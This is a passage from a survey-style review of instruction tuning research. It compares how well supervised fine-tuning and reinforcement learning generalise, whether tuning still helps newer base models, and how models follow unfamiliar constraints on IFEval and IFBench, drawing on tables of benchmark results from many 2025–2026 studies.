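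SFT evidently taught something that transferred, and further SFT then undid it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT only memorises. The early peak is of limited use to developers, however. Jin and colleagues found it by testing every checkpoint under the changed rules, and a developer who doesn't know what will change can't do that. Nor can a developer detect the later decline from the loss on familiar problems, because that loss was still falling.

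They saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning. Its average on six held-out benchmarks fell from 55.3% at the best SFT checkpoint to 51.1% at the end of SFT, then rose to 54.6% after RL. But its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark among the six, fell from 61.4% to 52.1% and rose only to 52.3% after RL.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of SFT's apparent failure arises because every training prompt states the same rule, so a model can fit the training examples without using it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban examples always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt told the models to write 1,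 2, 3 or 4 instead, and both scored zero.

To find out why, the researchers built a fake version of the test. The prompt still asked for numbers, but the scoring program accepted only the old words, so a model could succeed only by ignoring that instruction. Qwen solved 93% of the Sokoban puzzles in this version and Llama 90%, so both could still play the game but weren't reading the part of the prompt that had never changed. In the card game, however, Llama scored 68% on the fake version and Qwen only 1%, so Qwen's mistakes there had some other cause.

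Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves and explained what they meant, and the card examples gave the face cards different values. Separately, they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. The table shows success rates for Qwen. The two-box puzzle also has a larger grid than the training puzzles. The last column uses the rule from Chu and colleagues' test.

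| Training | Sokoban as trained | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 71% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 90% | 69% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

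Varied prompts almost completely fixed the problem with renamed moves, but they barely helped on the original card test, where success rose from 6% to 7%. The face cards in training never counted for more than 10, so that test required unfamiliar numbers as well as a new rule. Worked reasoning made the difference there. Lin and colleagues are therefore right about the fixed prompts, but fixed prompts alone don't explain the failure that Chu and colleagues reported in the card game.

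The comparison with RL has weaknesses too. The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B model with RL on the same tasks and used only its correct responses as the worked reasoning, so the SFT model was learning from a model trained with RL. The RL version of Llama solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, which makes it a weak baseline, although it did better than the best SFT model on five-card hands (37% to 23%). The researchers also used the test scores to choose the best checkpoint for each method.

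The fixed-prompt result matters for instruction tuning in general because broad collections such as Flan 2022 contain instructions for many hundreds of tasks, so a model can't do well on them by ignoring the instruction. The experiment by Chu and colleagues used one rule per task, which makes it closer to the narrow fine-tuning a company might do for a single product.

### Longer training, better data and stronger models

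In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT on mathematics helps with other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 problems with long worked reasoning from a stronger model. After one pass through the data, mathematics had improved a lot, science and coding only a little, and IFEval had fallen, which seemed to support the memorisation view. But when training continued for eight passes, most of the scores that had dropped ended above the base model's.

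With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000 on most tests, including a graduate-level science test (59.9% to 46.8%). Performance clearly fell across the tests only when training was very aggressive, with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never declined.

The researchers also varied the training data. The first three datasets below contain the same mathematics questions. Countdown is an arithmetic game much like Chu and colleagues' card game.

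| Training data | Mathematics | Coding | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning and solutions | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

Poor solutions made the model worse even at mathematics, so researchers who trained on them could easily conclude that SFT doesn't generalise. The Countdown result is the hardest to explain as memorisation. The game involves no algebra or geometry, yet training on it raised the mathematics score by almost 14 points. The model may have learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking when an approach fails. A supporter of the elicitation view could reply that the knowledge was already in the base model, and other results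 are consistent with that. Countdown barely helped InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was weaker at reasoning, and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained little or nothing from the full mathematics data.

Ren and colleagues' curve dips early and then recovers, almost the opposite of the early peak and decline that Jin and colleagues found. The two teams used different models and data, and the card-game examples were much shorter than the worked solutions. With either curve, testing a single checkpoint can give a misleading answer about SFT.

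SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same base model, questions and number of updates, but results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is generally better, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and GRPO is sensitive to its setup.

### Matching the number of attempts

Most comparisons give SFT and RL the same questions, but the model usually learns more from each question under RL because it makes several attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected for this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 sets of general reasoning tasks. RL used eight attempts per question and raised the average score on the general tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per question matched RL on mathematics but scored lower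 on the general tasks.

The gap between SFT and RL narrowed as the amounts of data became more equal. When SFT had about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced during training, it came close to RL on general reasoning. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total RL had produced, brought it level. This is surprising, but Hou and colleagues suggest that many of the incorrect attempts contained correct intermediate steps.

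The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per question, solutions from an RL-trained copy of the same model worked better than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a 70/30 mixture of the two worked better still. With the full 138,000 attempts, a 90/10 mixture gave SFT a higher general average than RL. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap between SFT and RL to data, and filters the SFT examples to close it.

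More attempts at the same questions may help because they cover more of the rare solution methods. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in the data and found 138, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often, and more successfully, on non-mathematical questions. They also analysed a very simple transformer in which each question has $K$ correct solutions. SFT generalises to methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the examples, but it is right at most half the time on problems that need a method making up $1/K$ or less. RL learns all the methods equally, but the proof assumes that it can optimise the exact expected reward. In practice, a model may never produce a solution that uses a rare method.

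This study has two limitations. Most of the best dataset came from a model already trained with RL, so SFT depended on RL for its examples, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Some of the general scores also probably reflect formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, far below what guessing would give, probably because the grading program often failed to find its answer. The base model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%, so part of RL's apparent gain in reasoning may come from giving answers the program could read.

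### Which of the original claims survive

Long SFT on answers alone, with the same rule in every prompt, leaves a model unable to adapt when the rule changes, and RL from the same starting point does better. Two other teams reproduced the SFT failure. However, SFT with the same loss function generalised well when the training data had varied prompts, worked reasoning or more solutions per question, so the claim that models need RL to generalise doesn't hold up. SFT leads to memorisation under certain conditions, which are common enough in practice to be worth worrying about.

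The claim that RL generalises also needs qualifying. RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and some of its benefit comes from preserving or restoring what the model could already do. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT could improve a model more than RL on an instruction-following task, but harmed its other abilities more. The finding that SFT must come first still holds for base models that can't produce an answer in a form a program can check.

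RL still has the advantage of generating good training data, which the replies tend to understate. The SFT models that matched or beat RL in the studies by Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues learned largely from examples that RL-trained models produced. Copying such examples may be enough once they exist, but someone still has to produce them.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is a useful practical example because the Allen Institute published its data and its results after each stage. The seven-billion-parameter Think model, which writes long reasoning before it answers, had about 2.27 million SFT examples. Roughly 359,000 of them were for training it to meet precise requirements. Stronger models wrote the responses, and for the precise-requirement examples the developers kept only those that passed a program's checks.

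Imitation was effective at this stage. SFT on 100,000 reasoning examples gave an earlier Olmo model an IFEval score of 35.7%. Adding up to 100,000 examples with precise requirements raised the score to 70.4%, while adding ordinary chat data raised it only to 48.8%. The examples with precise requirements resembled the test, so the gain is stronger evidence that relevant data helps than that the model generalises.

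Further imitation later stopped helping. The developers took a seven-billion-parameter model that had finished SFT, which averaged 70.3% on a set of benchmarks, and trained it further on responses from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2%. The smaller model's scores fell on every benchmark, to an average of 64.5%. The developers took this as a sign that learning from imitation was nearing saturation. They then used the same responses, paired with bad ones from a tiny model, for preference training. This raised the average to 72.9%, so the good responses still contained something useful. Saturation is a plausible explanation for the earlier drop, but Ren and colleagues' results suggest another, that a short run on new reasoning data can lower scores before it raises them.

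The table shows how instruction following changes across the three stages for the Think model and for the Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning. Both have seven billion parameters.

| Model and test | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, IFEval | 77.9% | 75.9% | 88.2% |
| Think, IFBench | 30.0% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| Instruct, IFEval | 81.7% | 82.0% | 85.8% |
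| Instruct, IFBench | 27.4% | 29.3% | 32.3% |

Of the training stages after SFT, RL made the largest difference to the Think model, and its effect didn't depend on preference training. In a shorter experiment, the model scored 82.8% on IFEval when RL directly followed SFT, about the same as the 82.3% it scored with preference training in between. RL raised the 32-billion-parameter Think model's IFBench score from 34.4% to 47.6%, and the score reached 68.1% when the developers extended RL from 750 steps to 2,300. However, the longer run lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by five points.

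These gains don't show that RL generally works better than SFT. During RL, a program rewarded the model for meeting the constraints in about 30,000 prompts, and some of those constraints were of the types that IFEval tests. IFBench is the fairer test because its constraints were new to the model. The stages also used different prompts and amounts of compute, so their results don't show whether SFT on an equal number of successful attempts would have done as well.

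SFT accounts for most of the Instruct model's final IFEval score, and RL added less than four points. The 32-billion-parameter version's IFEval score hardly changed across the three training stages (87.7%, 87.3% and 88.8%), although its IFBench score rose from 29.7% to 36.3% and then 39.7%. RL for the Instruct models used about 38,000 constraint prompts, more than for the Think models, so a shortage of these prompts can't explain the smaller gains. The Think models may have gained more because long reasoning lets them check a draft against its requirements, but their RL also allowed much longer responses, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

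## Does instruction tuning still help newer base models?

The three views imply different results for better base models. If instruction tuning teaches a general skill that pretraining doesn't supply, newer base models should need it about as much as older ones did. If tuning mainly brings out existing abilities, tuned models should improve as their base models do, and tuning should add less when a base model already shows those abilities without it. If models memorise their tuning examples, the examples limit how well the tuned model performs, so old or weak ones could hold back a strong base model.

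"Help" can refer to the tuned model's final score or to its gain over the base model. One can rise while the other falls, and the gain depends heavily on how researchers test the base model.

### The same examples at five points in pretraining

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tuned each of five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, so that only the base model varied. Three checkpoints came from ordinary pretraining and two from mid-training, which was meant to improve science and mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-level problems.

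| Checkpoint | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: after | Gain | MATH500: before | MATH500: after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 13.2 | 45.1 | +31.9 | 14.6 | 13.4 | −1.2 |
| Middle of pretraining | 19.4 | 50.7 | +31.3 | 11.6 | 17.6 | +6.0 |
| End of pretraining | 24.4 | 60.4 | +36.0 | 11.4 | 21.6 | +10.2 |
| Middle of mid-training | 64.5 | 75.7 | +11.2 | 11.6 | 31.4 | +19.8 |
| End of mid-training | 65.5 | 75.5 | +10.0 | 16.6 | 33.0 | +16.4 |

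On GSM8K, the tuned model's score rose until mid-training and then levelled off, while the gain from tuning fell from 36 points to about 10. The gain shrank partly because a model that already gets 65% right has less room to improve, but tuning also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors at the end of mid-training (29%) than at the end of pretraining (48%).

On MATH500 the gain from tuning mostly grew, probably because the prompts contained no worked examples. The GSM8K prompts contained eight, which help a base model use what it has learned. The model evidently improved at competition mathematics during mid-training, since its score on the full MATH test, with four worked examples in the prompt, rose from 5.7% at the end of pretraining to 17.5% at a checkpoint partway through mid-training. Without examples, its untuned MATH500 score barely changed over the first half of mid-training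 (11.4% and 11.6%). Tuning let the model use the improvement without examples to copy, as the elicitation view predicts.

The five checkpoints share a design and a size, so they only approximate five generations of models, and these examples covered only mathematics. For instruction following, Lin and colleagues report IFEval scores for the Allen Institute's post-training of OLMo 2 7B. The finished base model scored 23.0%, and the score rose to 67.7% after SFT, 73.2% after preference training and 75.6% at the end. SFT therefore accounted for about 45 of the 53 points gained. Mid-training had improved this ability only slightly, as the untuned model scored 15.7% at the end of pretraining and 16.1% partway through mid-training. So as the base model improved, tuning added less in school mathematics but nearly as much as before in meeting constraints, which fits the general-skill view better.

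### Reusing an old model's tuning

Lin and colleagues also asked whether a new base model needs its own tuning at all. They subtracted an old base model's weights from those of its tuned version, then added the difference to a new base model with the same architecture:

$$\theta'_{\text{new}} \approx \theta_{\text{new}} + (\theta'_{\text{old}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes a base model's weights and $\theta'$ those of the tuned version. The procedure involves no further training. The table shows the results of swapping the tuning between Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

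| Base model | Source of the tuning | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | None | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.0 | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.1 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.0 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

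Applying Llama 3.0's instruction tuning to the Llama 3.1 base model raised its IFEval score from 36.4% to 83.3%. Meta's own Llama 3.1 instruct model scored 80.5%. That difference is within IFEval's sampling error, so the old tuning worked about as well as the new one.

The swap also separates the effect of the base model from that of post-training, which developers usually change together. Between the two versions, Meta's instruct model improved from 28.8% to 50.3% on MATH, and most of that improvement came from post-training. The old base model with the new post-training scored 44.7%, while the new base model with the old post-training scored only 29.9%. On IFEval, by contrast, the new base model did better than the old one with either version's post-training.

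Llama's instruct models had been through more than instruction tuning, so these results don't isolate its effect. A further test does, using only the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage of Tülu 3. The SFT model, built on Llama 3.1, scored 72.0% on IFEval. Adding the weight changes from SFT to the Llama 3.0 base model raised that model's score from 34.5% to 69.1%.

Transferring the weight changes from tuning one base model to another fails when the two models differ too much. The final OLMo 2 checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K without tuning. Adding the changes from tuning a checkpoint midway through mid-training raised this to 77.1%, slightly more than tuning the final checkpoint directly. Changes from a checkpoint at the end of pretraining gave 70.3%, but those from an early pretraining checkpoint cut the score to 19.6%. In the other direction, changes from tuning mid-training checkpoints did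 not help the pretraining checkpoints.

Lin and colleagues infer that transfer works best between models that are linearly connected, meaning that models with weights on the straight line between them also perform well. When the weights have moved far, an adjustment suited to the old values can disrupt the new ones. But the damage was easy to repair. Tuning the 19.6% model on the mathematics examples raised its score to 78.6%.

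The transferred changes also helped much more when the model was already capable. Adding OLMo 2's SFT changes raised IFEval from 15.7% to 51.4% at the end of pretraining and from 16.1% to 64.3% partway through mid-training. At a very early checkpoint, which scored at chance on MMLU, IFEval rose only from 12.2% to 13.7%. This is consistent with the elicitation view, but the early checkpoint's weights were also the furthest from those on which the changes were learned, so either low ability or this distance could explain the failure.

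Old tuning is also worth reusing only while it offers something the new model lacks. Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 3.0's instruct model on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, then added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1's instruct model. On a translated version of MMLU, the Turkish score rose from 27.7% to 43.2% and the Malagasy from 27.6% to 32.3%. The Sinhala score fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1's instruct model was already better at Sinhala than the tuned Llama 3.0 model.

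### Which examples help which models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, varied the training examples as well as the base model. They produced more than 1,000 tuned models from 12 base models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters. The main comparison covers ten of the base models, each tuned on 1,000 examples from one of ten datasets and tested on 12 benchmarks. The study can't show a trend over time because the base models came from different developers rather than successive generations of one family.

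Two general datasets written by OpenAI models, Alpaca and UltraChat, helped fairly consistently. Mathematics data mostly helped with mathematics, but one coding dataset helped with a wider range of tasks. Some base models benefited from almost every dataset, while others barely improved. The base models' original language made surprisingly little difference, and tuning on English examples also raised scores on Chinese and Japanese exams.

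FLAN data made most results worse. The exception was Natural Questions, a question-answering test whose training set was part of the FLAN data. These results aren't directly comparable with the early findings they seem to reverse, because each FLAN dataset in this study drew on only two to five sources, whereas the gains in the original experiments depended on a wide variety of tasks. The examples were also often very short. Those in the FLAN knowledge set averaged about 22 words, compared with nearly 400 in UltraChat. A modern base model that learns to answer in a word or two may no longer work through a problem first.

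LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples brought little improvement compared with Alpaca and UltraChat. In LIMA's own test, they had beaten 52,000 Alpaca examples, but here the datasets were the same size and Alpaca had been cleaned. Most of the benchmarks also scored correct answers, while LIMA's evidence came from preference comparisons. LIMA's argument that a small dataset is enough held up better. In the three base models that Harada and colleagues tested with more data, 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over 1,000.

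The best general predictor of success was how predictable the base model already found the training data. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{j-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean token loss. An answer with a mean loss of 0.77, like the three-token answer about Paris in the first section, has a perplexity of about 2.2. The model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

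Data with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains. Similarity in meaning between the training data and a benchmark predicted little of the gain, with a correlation of 0.11 that wasn't statistically significant. But low perplexity may not cause the gains, because low-perplexity datasets may also be clearer or better written.

In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) dealt with part of this problem by holding the instructions constant. They collected responses from several strong models to about 80,000 reasoning and coding problems, discarded those with wrong answers, and kept the responses to which the base model assigned the highest probability. Mistral 7B averaged 36.3% across the benchmarks after tuning on these, compared with 32.7% after tuning on responses from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool. Llama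 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% and 38.8% respectively, and 31.7% when tuned on three times as many randomly chosen responses.

So the strongest teacher doesn't necessarily write the best examples for a given base model. The result fits the elicitation view, since the most useful responses were close to what the base model might have written. It also agrees with the earlier evidence from *RL's Razor* that SFT does less damage when its examples resemble the model's own outputs.

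A newer base model can still do much worse when tuned on old replies than on new ones. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 requests that people had typed to chatbots. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the chatbots' original replies from mid-2023, using a judge model to pick the best reply when there were several. The tuned model scored 4.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench. When they instead used new replies from Llama 3.1 405B to the same requests, the score was 6.82.

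The version tuned on the old replies scored 3.36 on follow-up questions. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the untuned base model scored 5.31 on these questions with three worked examples in its prompt. The set-ups differ, but tuning on hundreds of thousands of dated replies may have left the model worse at follow-up questions than a good prompt would have.

Ma and colleagues also compared replies from Llama 3.1 405B with replies from the weaker Gemma 2 27B. The stronger teacher gave better results for all four base models, even Gemma 2 9B, which is from the same family as the weaker teacher. The advantage ranged from 0.18 points for Qwen2.5 7B to 1.05 for OLMo 2 13B.

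The two studies can be reconciled because they drew on different kinds of responses. Zhang and colleagues chose among recent responses that had passed a check, so quality was already high and fit with the base model could make the difference. The 2023 responses came from 25 models of very uneven ability. A developer with a new base model should probably replace poor old responses first, then choose the good ones that suit the model best. The old instructions can stay. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, Ma and colleagues found that human-written instructions beat those generated by a language model, even when the number of examples and the teacher model were the same.

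### When the base model seems to win

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (January 2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues reported that base models often matched or beat their instruct versions. They tested models from 0.6 billion to about one trillion parameters on mathematics and clinical calculations.

Their measure was pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of 20 attempts is correct. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of solving the problem is:

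$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

A model that succeeds only 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 20 attempts. Pass@20 therefore shows whether a model can produce a correct answer, but is a poor guide to whether someone asking once would get it.

The table shows pass@20 on GSM8K, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | No examples: base | No examples: instruct | Eight examples: base | Eight examples: instruct |
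|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

The large gaps in the columns without examples are unreliable because Munjal and colleagues sampled answers from the base and instruct models differently. For the base models, they used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts each of the 20 attempts with a different one of the model's most likely first tokens and then always picks the most probable next token. They sampled the instruct models at a temperature of 0.05, which almost eliminates randomness. At that temperature, a token that would normally be twice as likely as another is picked about a million times as often, so the instruct models made nearly the same attempt 20 times.

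The answer formats differed too. Instruct models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free-form text. Formatting failures probably explain some of the gap. Without examples, the instruct version of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below the instruct version of Qwen3 0.6B on school mathematics, a difference that is unlikely to reflect their actual ability.

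On MATH500, the gap between base and instruct models depended on the grading program. Qwen3 14B's base model beat its instruct model by 10.8 points with one grader, but by only 0.8 points with another, Math-Verify. For Kimi K2, which version scored higher depended on the grader, though the gap was less than a point either way. A manual check found that Math-Verify could reject a correct fraction because the model had written it with a different LaTeX command. The other grader accepted the fraction, but both rejected the answer "C" when the reference was "(C)". Small models scored higher after instruction tuning with both graders. Llama 3's three-billion-parameter version scored 29.0% as a base model and 67.2% as an instruct model with the first grader, and 33.6% and 64.2% with Math-Verify.

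The clinical test, MedCalc, consists of calculations such as a patient's risk score. Without worked examples, the base models of Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 beat their instruct versions, by 51.7% to 44.9% and 76.2% to 70.1% respectively, but DeepSeek V3.1's instruct version was ahead by almost three points. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts can include the right answer by luck. Some of the figures also look like errors, because the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which is very unlikely for two unrelated models.

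Munjal and colleagues also cited Kimi K2's instruct model as evidence that tuning is brittle. It scored 94.2% on MATH500 but 76.3% on problems altered to defeat familiar solution methods. The comparison includes no base-model scores for the altered problems, so it can't show that instruction tuning caused the drop.

The narrower result is that large base models can often produce a correct answer in at least one of 20 varied attempts. This supports the elicitation view but doesn't show that tuning has stopped helping. A fair comparison would use the same sampling for both groups, which Munjal and colleagues left to future work.

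In a different test, a similar base model appeared to gain a lot from post-training. *TrainExplorer* (2026) evaluates AI agents that post-train other models. The base model Qwen3 1.7B scored 12.7% on GSM8K before post-training, far below the 86.5% that Munjal and colleagues recorded for a base model about a third of its size. It scored 77.2% after the agent Claude Code, using the language model Kimi K3, had post-trained it. The agents weren't restricted to instruction tuning, so instruction tuning may not account for the whole gain. But the apparent gain from post-training can range from negative to more than 60 points, depending on how researchers test the base model.

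### Base models that have already seen instructions

The comparison becomes harder still when pretraining includes instruction data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) measured the effect by training two models from the same checkpoint for another 50,000 steps, one on natural text alone and the other with 7% instruction data mixed in. The instruction data added about seven points on MMLU and similar amounts in mathematics and coding, gains large enough to change the order of models on public leaderboards.

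If a developer then instruction-tunes both models, the second starts higher and may gain less, although it has received more instruction data in total. A researcher who looked only at this last stage could conclude that newer base models need less instruction data, when their developers have just supplied some of it earlier. This may partly explain the smaller GSM8K gains after OLMo 2's mid-training, because the mid-training data was also meant to improve mathematics.

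Adding instruction data to pretraining can also make later instruction tuning more effective. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write 200 million instruction-response pairs based on ordinary web pages, and mixed them into pretraining. Before instruction tuning, a 500-million-parameter model trained this way scored 25.3% on MMLU, which was no better than chance or the score of the same model trained on plain text. During tuning, it quickly pulled ahead of the plain-text model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that tuning was easier because it resembled pretraining. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) points out that they didn't test whether the advantage would survive reinforcement learning and heavy SFT on reasoning, which most current models go through.

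According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), when only about 1% of mid-training samples are instruction data, the model needs significantly less instruction tuning later and reinforcement learning is more effective.

It is less clear whether instruction data in pretraining adds ability or just makes it visible sooner. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes an encoder, a model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. The model could follow instructions without any tuning after pretraining that included a little instruction data, but changing the schedule of the data mixture hardly affected its performance after fine-tuning. The developers suspect that the mixture changes how well a model appears to do when prompted but barely changes the knowledge that fine-tuning builds on. If that also holds for assistants, some of the seven-point difference in the Index experiment would disappear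 once both models had been tuned.

Including post-training data in pretraining may also have benefits that appear only after further fine-tuning. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed music-related text into pretraining, then used the same text for post-training. This barely changed performance on that text right after post-training, but the model retained more of that performance after further tuning on chemistry. The experiment used subject-area text, not instructions, so applying its result to instruction tuning is a guess.

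### What developers do now

Developers of leading open models still use SFT, often a great deal of it. *GLM-5* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) both describe SFT followed by several stages of reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), SFT also comes first, and the developers credit it with the model's basic conversational and instruction-following abilities. The model performed best after about one and a half passes through the data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and combining them into one model through on-policy distillation.

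SFT doesn't always come before reinforcement learning. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models published in November, three sizes had SFT after reinforcement learning, two went straight from mid-training to SFT with no reinforcement learning, and the smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, had no SFT.

Newer models are tuned on far more data than the early work on small datasets would suggest. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three passes of 40 billion tokens each. In *Motif 3* (2026), one training step processes 33 million tokens, roughly 44 times the length of the entire LIMA dataset. This doesn't refute LIMA, whose examples taught a model to chat, because SFT now has to demonstrate long procedures as well as the form of a helpful answer. Most of Laguna's data records a model working through software tasks. Only about 22% covers anything other than agents'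 work, and it was included so that the model wouldn't forget its other abilities. GLM-5's developers also used much more coding and agent data than they did for their previous model. In A.X K2's SFT data, examples with long reasoning contain about 13 times as many tokens as those without.

Developers also routinely use existing examples on new base models. Motif 3's SFT data came mainly from datasets that Nvidia had released with its Nemotron models. Palmyra x6's developers settled on their examples and training objective over 12 runs, then applied both to a more advanced base model (*Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, 2026). They changed the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) at the same time, so the effect of the new base model can't be isolated. K2-Horizon's developers instead generated new examples with recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and didn't filter out incorrect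 attempts for most of the training.

Developers' continued use of SFT shows that they think it is worthwhile, but not how much it contributes. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) measures its effect directly on a recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 1,781 tasks that require several calls to public data services. SFT raised the model's single-attempt success rate from 17.6% to 27.2%, and reinforcement learning on the same tasks raised it to 30.9%. The paper calls the original model "base", but this may only mean the model as it was before this training, so it could already have had some instruction tuning.

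With four attempts per task, the starting model succeeded on 31.0% of tasks, the SFT version on 35.9% and the reinforcement-learning version on 46.9%. SFT's advantage over the starting model shrank from about ten points with one attempt to about five with four, which suggests that much of its effect was to make the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes complete.

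## Do models follow kinds of requirement they were not trained on?

A model may score high on IFEval only because it has practised that test's 25 types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which uses 58 other types to measure how well models follow unfamiliar constraints. The researchers collected some from chatbot users and wrote others themselves, keeping only those that a program could check. For example, a response might have to end every sentence with an emoji, keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, or use only words whose length is a prime number. The researchers combined the constraints with requests from real chatbot conversations to make 300 prompts, and people checked that each combination made sense.

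In mid-2025, even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench, which tests new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone is not enough evidence for this, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. For example, writing without commas is easier than writing only words of prime length, even for someone who has practised neither. Training experiments give better evidence, because the researchers control which constraints a model has seen.

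### What each training stage adds

The table shows Tülu 3 8B at different stages of its training. For the last row, the researchers started with the model after preference training and applied reinforcement learning (RL) on constraints instead of the RL stage used for the released model.

| Stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
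| Preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Released model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| RL on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model satisfied the constraints in nearly three-quarters of IFEval prompts but only a fifth of IFBench prompts. Preference training added about five points on IFBench, and reinforcement learning on constraints added another 19 points.

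To make the training prompts, the researchers attached constraints to requests from Tülu 3's SFT data. The constraints came from IFEval and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types that they wrote for training. A program checked each response, and the reward was a sum over the prompt's $n$ constraints:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the result of checking constraint $i$, and developers can adjust the multiplier $m_i$ and the weight $w_i$. If a passed check counts as 1 and every multiplier and weight is 1, a response that meets three of five constraints earns 3. The researchers trained the model with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt.

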